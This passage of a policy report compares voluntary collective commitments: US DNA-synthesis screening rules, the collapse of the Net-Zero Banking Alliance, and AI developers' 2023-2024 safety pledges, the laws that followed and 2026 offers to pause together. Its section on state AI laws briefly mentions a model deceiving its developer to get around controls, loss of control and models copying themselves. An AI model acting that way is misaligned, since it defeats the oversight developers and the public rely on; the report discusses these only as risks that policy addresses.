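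President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. On 5 May, nine days after the framework's start date, he ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. They missed the deadline by 15 months. In the meantime, Epstein and colleagues heard from researchers who were unsure which rules applied to them.

The replacement finally came on 5 November 2026, and it is stricter. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that scientists with federal life sciences funding will have to buy DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. These suppliers must verify their customers and use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has checked. NIST will also run realistic tests of the software and the suppliers. Flagged orders will go directly to federal authorities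 such as the FBI, which should make repeated attempts riskier for a malicious buyer.

Researchers who violate the policy can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, and the violation can count against their whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted whether NIST would have enough money, according to 王 (2026) in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*.

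The policy does not cover privately funded buyers. They carry out an estimated 25 percent of human pathogen research in the United States, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. A supplier with both kinds of customer may decide to screen everyone, but the policy gives a supplier that sells only to private buyers little reason to start.

A Senate bill introduced in January 2026, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, would direct the Commerce Department to require gene synthesis providers to screen orders and customers, no matter who pays for the order. A House bill followed on 31 August, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). Neither had become law as of 12 November, according to NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, which wants Congress to merge the two and pass the result early in its next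 term.

Britain published voluntary guidance for sellers and users of synthetic DNA in October 2024. A law proposed in December 2025 would make screening compulsory for every company that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the European Union, with fines of up to 5 percent of worldwide annual revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt it in 2027. A similar proposal in New Zealand has stalled because of a dispute over genetically modified organisms.

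American rules can influence sellers abroad without a treaty. Buyers in the United States purchase roughly 30 to 40 percent of the world's synthetic DNA, and foreign companies that want to sell to them have to meet American conditions. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that US regulation could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders. China has no national screening guidance, but two of its major providers, BGI and Tsingke Biotech, belong to the IGSC. A company with no American customers could still ignore the American rules, and in the example with ten sellers, two such companies are enough to cut the protection by more than half.

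## The banks' climate alliance that dissolved

A bank that stops lending to an oil company may only send it to another lender, just as a DNA maker that refuses an order may only send the buyer to a competitor. In April 2021, 43 banks founded the Net-Zero Banking Alliance (NZBA) to address this problem together. They promised to align the greenhouse gas emissions they financed with a path to net zero by 2050, when the world would add no more of these gases to the atmosphere than it removes. The alliance came to cover about two-fifths of the world's banking assets. Its six largest American members then left within about a month of each other, and the alliance closed less than a year later.

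### What the banks promised

The UN Environment Programme's finance initiative, UNEP FI, brought the banks together and ran the secretariat, but the banks led the alliance. According to UNEP FI's *43 banks launch Net-Zero Banking Alliance*, each bank had 18 months to set emissions targets for 2030, starting with the sectors where its loans financed the most pollution. Within 36 months it needed targets for all or most of nine sectors, including coal, oil and gas, power generation, steel and farming. It also had to publish its emissions every year and release a plan for meeting its targets.

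None of this obliged a bank to stop lending to fossil fuel companies. According to *Business as Usual* (Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez, 2024), some leading members refused to follow the International Energy Agency's path to net zero because it would have ruled out financing new oil, gas and coal exploration. Campaigners objected from the start, and BankTrack published *New bank climate initiative fails to grasp urgent need* (2021) the day after the launch.

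The secretariat compared each bank's targets with the rules, but UNEP FI did not count these reviews as assurance. A bank that missed a deadline could ask for an extension, usually of no more than a year. After that, a steering group of member banks could mark it "inactive" on the website for up to six months. The harshest penalty, which came next, was removal from the list, which left a bank in the same position as one that had resigned.

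Banks joined quickly on these terms. The founders came from 23 countries and had $28.5 trillion in assets, according to UNFCCC's *New Financial Alliance for Net Zero Emissions Launches* (2021). By October 2022 the alliance had 120 members with 39 percent of the world's banking assets. Two years later it had 144 members in 44 countries, with $74 trillion in assets, or 41 percent of the world total, according to Sustainability Online's *Withdrawal of banks from climate alliances risks eroding public trust*.

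For a while the rules even became stricter. In March 2024 members voted to also set targets for their capital markets business, which helps clients issue shares and bonds. UNEP FI (2024) noted that this was the largest source of emissions for some banks.

### Did members lend differently?

Sastry and colleagues tested this with the European Central Bank's records of business lending in the euro area from 2018 to 2023. The records covered 331 banking groups, including 34 alliance members.

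In 2018, before they joined, the members had average assets of €446 billion, against about €30 billion for the other banks. Of their worldwide lending, 1.39 percent went to mining (including coal, oil and gas extraction), against 0.47 percent for the others. Like Responsible Care, the alliance attracted the companies whose business involved more pollution. Membership also helped their reputations, since their ratings for environmental and social conduct rose by more than half a notch after they joined (a full notch is the step from AA to AAA).

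Sastry and colleagues measured whether lending to targeted sectors fell further, relative to other lending, at member banks than at banks outside the alliance. If a member's lending to the sectors it has targeted falls by 4 percent after it joins while its other lending rises by 1 percent, for example, the gap is 5 points. If banks outside the alliance show the same gap, membership has made no difference. The strictest test compared member and non-member banks lending to the same company in the same year, so that a fall in the company's own demand for credit would not be mistaken for restraint by the bank.

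They found almost no difference, and could rule out a relative cut of more than about 2.7 percent. Members did not charge companies in the targeted sectors noticeably more interest, and were about 3 percentage points more likely than before to start lending to a new company in those sectors. In an earlier version of the paper, Sastry, Marques-Ibanez and Verner (2024) reported that members did reduce credit to the sectors they had targeted, but no more than other banks did. Looking only at members' lending before and after would have made the alliance seem responsible for that reduction.

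Many banks say they would rather help polluters change than abandon them, so Sastry and colleagues also looked at the borrowers. Companies whose main lender had joined the alliance were no more likely to set an emissions target. Among 844 companies whose emissions the European carbon market records, those that borrowed from members did not make significantly larger cuts. Members also did not speed up their financing of renewable power after joining.

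This is strong evidence about the first two years of European membership, but weak evidence about American banks. It cannot show what members would have done by 2030, when their targets fell due, and it would miss any influence the alliance had on banks outside it. By contrast, *Walking the Talk?* (2025), which draws on surveys of 644 bank executives in 33 low- and middle-income countries, found that banks that had signed international climate initiatives had greener lending practices and that their borrowers were more likely to make green investments. But those initiatives were not limited to the NZBA, and greener banks may be more likely to sign.

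The alliance's defenders emphasise what it did for measurement. According to UNEP's *Net-Zero Banking Alliance 2024 Progress Report* (2024), when the alliance began, no bank had set a 2030 sector target consistent with limiting warming to 1.5°C or published a plan for reaching one. By May 2024, 118 members had targets and 76 had plans. Eco-Business' *As NZBA shuts down membership model, Southeast Asian banks reaffirm decarbonisation efforts* reports that the Malaysian bank CIMB, which sat on the steering group, credits the alliance with setting the market standard for robust targets.

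Although the banks used a common method, UNEP could not yet add up how their financed emissions had changed, because splitting the figures by year and type of target left too few to combine. Nobody had audited the banks' answers. *NZBA*, Aubineau's comment piece on the progress report, called the report a huge disappointment and argued that the alliance did not make sure its members had credible plans. UNEP itself described voluntary commitments as "no substitute" for climate policy.

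### Ten months of departures

Goldman Sachs left the alliance in December 2024, a month after Donald Trump won the US presidential election. Wells Fargo, Citigroup, Bank of America, Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan Chase had followed by 9 January 2025, according to Argus Media's *US banks withdraw from global climate alliance* (2025). Large Canadian banks left next, then Japanese ones. Trade Treasury Payments' *The domino effect of departures* counts 18 members lost between October 2024 and July 2025, an eighth of the total. They included some of the biggest members, and Sustainability Online puts the loss at 39 percent of the alliance's assets.

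The remaining members responded by loosening the alliance's rules. In April 2025 they dropped the requirement to align with 1.5°C in favour of "well below" 2°C, Furness (2025) reported in *Banks vote to loosen climate coalition membership rules*. BankTrack pointed out that they also turned rules that banks had to either follow or explain not following into recommendations, and scrapped a new duty to set targets for capital markets seven months before it was due to take effect. About 90 percent of members backed the changes, according to SDG News' *Has the Net-Zero Banking Alliance Abandoned its Climate Goals?* (2025), but Triodos, a Dutch bank that wanted stricter rules, left the alliance because of them.

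They did not stop the large banks from leaving, either. HSBC, Barclays and UBS all left in 2025. On 27 August the steering group paused the alliance's work and asked members to vote on replacing the alliance with published guidance that any bank could use. Insurance Journal's *Net-Zero Banking Alliance Folds After Mass Exodus by Members* (2025) reported that the alliance closed on 3 October, with immediate effect.

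### Why did they leave?

None of the big American banks gave an official reason for leaving, according to Climate Home, so most of the evidence of their motives comes from when they left and what they did next.

State officials had been threatening the banks for years. On 19 October 2022, 19 Republican attorneys general demanded documents from the six banks that later left the alliance. The Arizona Attorney General's *General Brnovich Joins Investigation into Six Major Banks Over ESG Investing* described the alliance as an agreement not to work with fossil fuel companies, a kind of joint refusal that antitrust law can forbid. The law firm Arnold & Porter thought an antitrust case would face "significant challenges" because members had not stopped serving those companies or accepted binding targets. Texas formally based its demands on consumer protection law.

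The alliance's best legal defence was its lack of power over its members. Two days before the demands arrived, its chair had published a letter stressing that each bank set its own targets and decided independently how to meet them. Stricter common rules on lending might have changed what banks did, but would also have strengthened the antitrust case.

Texas posed a more immediate threat. A 2021 state law forbids public contracts worth $100,000 or more with companies that "boycott" fossil fuels, and Attorney General Ken Paxton began reviewing several members under the law in October 2023. He barred Barclays three months later, saying it had declined to answer questions, according to The Bond Buyer's *JP Morgan joins exodus from climate group*. When Wells Fargo left, Paxton closed its review and said the bank had left "because of my request", according to Legal Newsline's *Wells Fargo exits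 climate alliance after Texas review*. The Texas Attorney General's *Following Attorney General Ken Paxton's Urging, All U.S. Based Major Banks Withdraw* (2025) then announced the same outcome for the reviews of Bank of America, Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan.

A bank in Texas could therefore gain something specific by leaving. Yet the six had endured the first investigation for more than two years and the Texas reviews for more than one. Barclays stayed for more than a year after its ban. State pressure alone does not explain why the American banks all left when they did.

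The change of government in Washington explains the timing much better, because all six banks left between the election and the inauguration. It probably also made the existing threats more serious, since the banks could no longer expect federal officials to favour climate commitments. Hartanto and colleagues studied 102 listed banks and found that investors tended to react more favourably to exits by American banks than to exits by other banks, which is consistent with the exits relieving political pressure.

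The cost of turning borrowers away is a weaker explanation. The lending records give no sign that European members had been turning borrowers away, and large banks kept leaving after the rules became optional. Still, investors did expect the promises to cost the banks money, since the founders' shares fell by about 2 percent when they joined, according to Yildirim and Vanwalleghem (2026), in *The rise and demise of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance*. A campaigner quoted in Mongabay's *Banking alliance aimed at limiting fossil fuel investments collapses* (2025) also said banks were getting "cold feet" as detailed plans fell due.

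Most of the American banks also kept their own targets at first. Morgan Stanley said its commitment to net zero "remains unchanged", according to The Bond Buyer's *Two more banks under Texas review quit climate group*. Sierra Club's *US Banks Quit Climate Alliances and Targets* reports that Wells Fargo later abandoned its targets while the other five still had theirs. That suggests membership in the alliance was the main liability, though a target is easy to retain once nobody reviews it.

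Members' doubts about each other matter more for the later exits. Barclays said it lacked confidence that the alliance could deliver meaningful climate action, according to Seneca ESG's *Net-Zero Banking Alliance Halts Operations Amid Major Bank Exits and Strategic Pivot*. By then many of the largest members had left.

### How one exit leads to another

Suppose five banks form an alliance. Membership is worth 1 to each bank for every member, including itself, because a larger alliance has more influence over borrowers. Membership also brings paperwork and political trouble, a burden of 4.5 for banks A and B, 3.5 for C, 2.5 for D and 1.5 for E. With five members, membership is worth 5 to each bank, so they all stay. Then an election raises A's burden to 5.5, which is more than membership is worth to it.

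| Members | Value of belonging | Next to leave | Its cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | A | 5.5 |
| 4 | 4 | B | 4.5 |
| 3 | 3 | C | 3.5 |
| 2 | 2 | D | 2.5 |
| 1 | 1 | E | 1.5 |

The whole alliance collapses, although only A's costs have changed. If B's cost had been 3.5, only A would have left. In either case, all five members would have been content to stay before the election, so an alliance's size is a poor guide to how well it will survive a shock.

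As members leave, staying can also become riskier, because those that remain are easier to single out. Paxton used Wells Fargo's departure to call on the others to leave.

A run of exits can happen without a cascade, because banks that face the same shock may each leave independently. That could account for most of the American exits, which came within weeks of one another after the same election. The later departures are harder to explain without some influence from the earlier ones. Hartanto and colleagues found that on several of the exit dates, the shares of banks still in the alliance fell, while those of the departing banks did not change significantly on average. Investors apparently thought that staying in a shrinking alliance was bad for a bank, but boards may have had other reasons for leaving.

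### What might have kept them in

In the example, a penalty of 1 for leaving would have prevented the collapse, because A loses only 0.5 by staying. The NZBA had no such penalty. Public membership gave banks a reason to join, through better ratings, but it also gave hostile officials a list of banks to investigate. State power worked against the alliance when Texas threatened member banks with a loss of business. A nuclear operator that ignores INPO, by contrast, still faces a regulator that can close its plant.

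The alliance's size did not make up for this, and it may have grown so large partly because it asked so little of its members. Had it charged banks for leaving, fewer would probably have joined, and the attorneys general would have had a better argument that members were bound to a common policy. *When climate commitments bite, banks retreat* (Stegeman, 2025) concluded that banks need binding rules. Stegeman is chief economist at Triodos, which had left the alliance because its voluntary rules were too weak. Rules that covered every bank would remove both the option of resigning and the reason to punish members. But the alliance's members were based in 44 countries, and no single regulator has authority over them all.

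## AI companies' pledges of 2023 and 2024, and the laws that followed

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises to the White House about how they would develop AI. In May 2024, 16 organisations made a more demanding set of promises at a summit in Seoul. Like the banks in the climate alliance, the signatories faced no penalty for breaking their promises, but they did not leave together as the banks did. Some never did what they had promised, and others rewrote their promises. Meanwhile, the European Union and three US states made parts of these promises compulsory.

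### Eight promises to the White House

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) groups the commitments under safety, security and trust. For safety, the companies would have staff and outside experts attack new models to find weaknesses (red-teaming), and would share information about dangers with each other and governments. For security, they would protect the weights of unreleased models and reward outsiders who reported flaws. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

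The other four commitments were meant to earn the public's trust. Companies would label AI-generated audio and images, report what each major new model could and could not do, study harms such as bias and loss of privacy, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

The text had almost no deadlines or numbers, and nobody was responsible for checking compliance. Its promises about particular models applied only to those more powerful than anything already released, so they did not cover a model just short of the frontier. In September 2023 eight more companies signed, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The version they signed covered any model more powerful than the signatory's own best. Apple became the sixteenth signatory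 in July 2024.

Many of the commitments were easy to accept because, as FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here* points out, the companies would probably have worked on those areas anyway. They intended to keep the commitments until regulation covered substantially the same issues. After Donald Trump won the 2024 election, FedScoop asked all 16 companies whether they still would. Inflection and Scale AI said yes, Nvidia said its position had not changed, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. Trump later revoked Biden's executive order on AI, but the commitments stayed in place.

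### Did the companies keep them?

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. Protecting model weights, for example, became three indicators: cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and access only for staff who need it. A company scored 1 on an indicator if documents it had published by 31 December 2024 showed that it met the indicator, and 0 otherwise.

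Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or about 76 percent, and settled the rest with their co-authors. They attribute much of the disagreement to vague promises, such as commitments to "protecting children" that did not say from what or how.

The average company scored 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 indicators (83 percent), and Apple came last with 4 (13 percent), though it had signed only five months before the cutoff. All 16 companies described what their models could do, which also helps sell the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

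The companies scored highest on labelling AI-generated sound and images, averaging 92 percent. That average is inflated because half the companies made no models that produce sound or images and mostly received the points automatically. The eight that made such models averaged 84 percent.

Protecting model weights had the lowest average, 17 percent. Eleven companies scored zero, and the best three, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, met two of the three indicators. (The paper's results section gives the average as 22.9 percent, but the scores it reports for individual companies are only consistent with 17.)

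A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that the company did nothing. Only the commitment to report on new models required companies to publish anything. A company that protects its model weights well may prefer not to publish details that could help thieves. Some signatories also develop few models of their own, so they have few weights to protect.

The need for secrecy is a weak justification for some of the other zero scores. Eight companies scored zero on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, but such a scheme works only if outsiders know about it. Even on the security of model weights, at least one company had published enough to meet each indicator, so the others could probably have disclosed more without making theft easier.

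High scores need the same caution, because a published policy does not prove that a company follows it. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for constructive steps even where a company's other actions undermined those steps. For example, Meta earned the point for protecting children because it partners with child safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

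The study also cannot show how much the pledge changed companies' behavior, because it has no scores from before July 2023 and no comparison group of companies that never signed. Large American factories must report their toxic releases, but AI companies had no duty to publish comparable records, so even a careful study could measure little more than what they chose to disclose.

### Why members of the Frontier Model Forum scored higher

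The six highest scores belonged to the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit industry association for the safe development of frontier AI. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Members averaged 74.4 percent, compared with 40.7 percent for the other ten companies.

The Forum may have helped, since it publishes technical reports intended partly to help companies keep such commitments. But its members already differed from the other signatories. They are large companies that build leading models, the main focus of the commitments, and all six were among the first seven to sign. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fitted the first signatories' existing business better than that of later signatories. The seventh, Inflection, was a much smaller company outside the Forum and scored only 36.7 percent.

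A small part of the gap also comes from the scoring. One indicator was whether a company belonged to a forum that shares information about risks, and Forum membership was the main way to meet it. Each indicator is worth 3.3 percentage points, and the gap is almost 34. To isolate the Forum's influence, researchers would need to score companies before and after they joined and compare them with similar companies that stayed out.

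The Forum's more distinctive contribution is an agreement, announced in 2025, to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Forum said in February 2026 that members had done so. The Forum did not say which companies had shared what. INPO is just as discreet, but its inspectors check that members act on its warnings.

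### A promise not to build

The Seoul commitments deal with severe risks and could require far more of a company. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to define thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable and explain how the company would keep its models below them. If a company could not keep the risks below these thresholds, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all", according to the text preserved in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

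A company that kept this promise might have to abandon a model it had already spent hundreds of millions of dollars on. But each company set its own thresholds and judged for itself whether a model had crossed them. Under the text, it could also change its approach later if it explained the change publicly.

Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined shortly before the Paris summit, bringing the number of signatories to 20 (MLex, 2025). By November 2025 at least 12 companies had published or announced frameworks, more than half of them that year, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). The timing suggests that the Paris deadline prompted some companies to write their frameworks, though European regulation was also approaching.

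The other signatories missed the deadline. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that eight of the 20, including all three Chinese companies, had not published the promised framework. The paper relies on *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. That list shows that two of the eight had published something: IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The list shows nothing from the other six, which were 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.

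According to the Future of Life Institute, Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai) still had no published framework by 3 June 2026, almost 16 months after the Paris summit. Both were still listed as signatories. The institute's index does not cover the other four. Mistral, which received a failing grade in the index, told Axios that the method penalises companies that release their weights, because their customers can add whatever safety controls they need (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). Even if that complaint about the grade is fair, it does not explain why Mistral failed to publish a document it had promised.

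A company may do safety work without having a framework. Chinese regulators require companies to register generative AI services that could influence public opinion, and to pass a security assessment before release. Zhang and colleagues say these rules mainly address content and ordinary security, not catastrophic risks. DeepSeek, which did not sign in Seoul, has reportedly tested its models for the ability to copy themselves and carry out cyberattacks, but has not published the results.

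It is also hard to hold companies to the frameworks they have. Under the Seoul text, companies or outsiders should be able to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, but the institute's reviewers found that few thresholds were quantitative. They also noted that OpenAI's leadership can overrule its safety advisory group, and that xAI's framework does not specify who decides.

Axios cautions that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Their grades therefore deserve some scepticism. The reviewers' opinions have much less effect on findings about whether a company has published a framework or removed a promise from one.

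### Promises that depend on rivals

When Anthropic wrote the first safety framework, it hoped that such policies would become voluntary industry standards or inform laws, according to its *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. It also expected that reaching a dangerous threshold would give it evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act.

Anthropic's own thresholds did have some effect. In May 2025 the company could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, had crossed one of them, so it released the model with stronger security for the weights and better defences against attempts to get around its safeguards. These precautions were much less burdensome than a pause, however, and the company could take them without giving up its competitive position.

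In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause dangerous AI development. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that he no longer thought "it made sense for us to make unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. In exchange, the company promised regular risk reports and a public roadmap of its safety plans, and the policy provides for outside reviewers to examine the reports.

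Outsiders can therefore learn more about what Anthropic is doing, but the company no longer promises to stop at a defined point. According to Zhang and colleagues, METR's policy director worried that without clear thresholds, danger could increase gradually and never set off an alarm.

Ten months earlier, in April 2025, OpenAI had said in the second version of its Preparedness Framework that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had changed. It would also announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

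The institute's reviewers concluded that Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta had weakened its own. They blamed Anthropic's retreat for undermining frameworks across the industry. However, OpenAI had adopted a clause making exceptions for competitors before Anthropic did.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the threat of a race can sustain pacing, so responding to a rival's conduct is not in itself a flaw. But in the model, each firm's restraint also leads others to show restraint, and the companies' clauses mostly leave this out. The clauses specify when a company may loosen its safeguards, and each company decides for itself whether a rival's conduct justifies doing so.

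If four developers had safeguards at levels 5, 4, 3 and 1, and each could drop to one level above the least careful, the first three could all drop to 2. Each would still be more protective than the fourth, as OpenAI's clause requires, but total protection would fall from 13 to 7 even though the fourth developer had changed nothing. A clause that committed companies to raise their safeguards when others did would have the opposite effect. Anthropic and OpenAI have since offered to slow down if enough others do the same, which is closer to that kind of commitment.

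### What the laws require

Companies can ignore or rewrite frameworks they adopt voluntarily, so lawmakers have begun to make frameworks mandatory. The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose AI models since August 2025. A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how to meet them. Signing the code is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign has to show by other means that it complies with the Act.

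For the most capable models, the code covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. Companies have to define levels of risk by what a model can do, including at least one level that no current model has reached, and estimate when their models might reach that level. They also have to set points during development at which they will retest a model. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) treats risk assessment as continuing throughout a model's life, rather than as a single test before release.

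Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral signed the whole code, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign but remained subject to the Act.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires every large frontier developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, signed that December, is nearly identical but stricter in places.

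| | EU AI Act and code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | August 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Safety framework | Required before a model goes on the market | Publish and follow | Publish and follow |
| Time to report a serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Time to report an imminent danger to life | – | 24 hours | 24 hours |
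| Highest fine | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million | $3 million for repeat violations |

These laws bind companies that never made a pledge. xAI, for example, was never publicly named as a signatory of the White House commitments, but California's law still applies to it.

The laws also create duties that some companies had not accepted voluntarily. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body about serious incidents. Google DeepMind said in its framework only that it would "aim to share" information with governments about a model that posed a serious unmitigated risk. California law now sets both companies a deadline for reporting.

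SB 53 and the RAISE Act require developers to report four kinds of critical safety incident, only one of which can be a near miss. Stolen or tampered weights and loss of control over a model count only if someone dies or is injured as a result. The third kind is harm that a catastrophic risk has already caused. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. INPO's members, by contrast, also have to report ordinary mistakes.

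The American fines are small for the companies they cover. New York's law applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). For a company just over that threshold, a $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue, while the European maximum of 3 percent would be about $15 million. If releasing a model without the promised tests earned a developer an extra $20 million, even a certain fine of $1 million would not change the decision. The state laws probably have more influence through lawsuits, bad publicity and the fear of tougher rules than through fines.

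### When a promise becomes enforceable

A law that makes companies keep their promises also gives them a reason to promise less. A company risks little by pledging to pause if nobody can enforce the pledge, but once a state can punish it for breaking its own framework, its safest legal choice is a framework that is easy to follow. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal for federal legislation, points out that the state laws do not guarantee that a framework is adequate and that developers can revise their safety commitments at will.

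Events since 2025 fit this pattern but do not prove it. As the American and European deadlines approached, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks, while four of the five weakened their promises to pause. Anthropic dropped its promise less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect. However, it blamed competition, not the law, and OpenAI had added its clause about rivals before SB 53 was signed.

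ARI's solution is for the federal government to set minimum standards that it could not later lower to suit the industry. Developers could exceed these standards, but could not escape them by rewriting their own frameworks. ARI also wants the government to be able to stop dangerous development or deployment in an emergency. Such an order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it.

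### Who checks the frameworks?

Illinois went further than the other two states by requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Its law, SB 315, takes effect at the start of 2027 and is the first state law with such a requirement, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). California's SB 53 has a weaker requirement, that developers' frameworks describe how they use outside parties to assess catastrophic risks.

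An auditor can check a developer's compliance, meaning whether it does what its framework says, and the framework's adequacy, meaning whether following it would keep the risk acceptably low. A company that promises to test each model for an afternoon, and does so, would pass a compliance check but should fail an adequacy check. Responsible Care's outside reviewers checked only compliance.

ARI would always leave judgements about adequacy to the government, since they amount to deciding how much risk the public should accept. It would let private auditors take over some compliance checks, but only gradually, because, it says, no healthy market of independent verifiers exists yet. At first, government examiners would do all the work. Later, each developer would also choose an accredited auditor for each type of risk, and eventually the government would assign a second auditor. An auditor chosen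 and paid by the developer has a reason to be lenient, and a second auditor the developer did not choose would make any leniency easier to spot.

Illinois's first audits depend on having enough competent auditors by 2028. If there are too few, developers could pay for certificates that provide little evidence of safety.

### The case for waiting

The best argument against legislating early is that nobody yet knows which safety practices work. A law passed in 2023 might have made companies spend years on tests that measured the wrong thing. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that voluntary commitments let companies try different approaches, think about more than minimising legal risk, and follow similar practices in countries with different laws. Holden Karnofsky, whose work Zhang and colleagues discuss, argued that voluntary frameworks could serve as prototypes for regulation.

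The laws borrowed from the companies' own frameworks, which supports allowing a period of experiment before legislating, but not waiting indefinitely. After two years of voluntary commitments, eight of the 20 Seoul signatories still lacked the framework they had promised, and further delay would have done little to make them write one.

Technical definitions can also become outdated. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Only a handful of models exceeded that threshold when the Act was adopted, but hundreds may do so within a few years. A fixed threshold can also miss dangerous models, because more efficient training lets a model below it become as dangerous as one above it. ARI proposes a threshold ten times as high for its own law, together with a minimum of $100 million a year in training costs, and wants regulators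 to review the computing threshold regularly.

Other objections concern cost and competition. IBM told FedScoop that it opposed burdensome rules such as mandatory outside audits, along with "discussions of existential risk that aren’t grounded in science or reality". Large companies can afford audits and legal advice more easily than small ones, just as large DNA makers can more easily afford screening. New York's revenue threshold partly answers this objection by exempting small developers, but it would also exempt a small company that builds a dangerous model.

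Companies operating nationwide also complain about having to follow different rules in each state. President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025, but Zhang and colleagues say that overriding them generally takes an act of Congress. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each proposed a federal law. A weak federal law that replaced the state ones could remove duties that companies already have.

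These objections apply less to SB 53 and the RAISE Act than to a law that prescribed particular tests. Both laws mostly let developers choose their own methods, then require them to publish those methods and follow them, so they are unlikely to lock in a bad test. They also leave a developer free to choose weak methods. A stricter law would prevent that but would do more damage if lawmakers chose the wrong standard.

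Voluntary pledges have continued alongside the laws. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that six companies signed an accord with the White House in September 2026. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* reports that several developers agreed to ten further principles in Britain that December.

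## The 2026 call to slow AI together, and antitrust law

The pledges of 2023 and 2024 let each developer decide for itself when to hold back. In 2026 some of the largest developers began saying they might slow down if their rivals did too. Such an offer directly addresses the collective action problem, but it comes close to what antitrust law forbids. Six days after the heads of four companies spoke in favor of slowing down, their customers sued them.

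### An offer with a condition

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that, as of May, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's codebase. If models kept taking on more of the company's work, one might eventually design and train its successor without human help, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. Anthropic said that this had not happened and might never happen, but that it could increase the risk of people losing control of AI.

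Anthropic said it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. That would require a way to confirm that developers in several countries had stopped, which nobody has yet. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and a developer that secretly continued could take the lead. The developers would also have to agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides. A single company could stop immediately, but Anthropic argued that this would mostly change who led.

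Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, recalls an earlier appeal without such a condition, the 2023 open letter that asked every developer to stop large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused, because none could be confident that the others would follow.

A company risks little by making a conditional offer if it doubts the condition will ever be met. The offer can still be useful. In the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms may race only because each expects the other to. An offer to slow down gives a rival some reason to revise that expectation, but a firm that preferred to race could make the same offer to look responsible. Working on ways to check compliance would be better evidence of sincerity, and Anthropic promised to do some of this work.

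On 11 July, protesters marched from OpenAI's office to Anthropic's and demanded that the head of every major AI company publicly commit to pausing if all the others credibly did so, according to *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (Sloan, 2026).

### The staff petition

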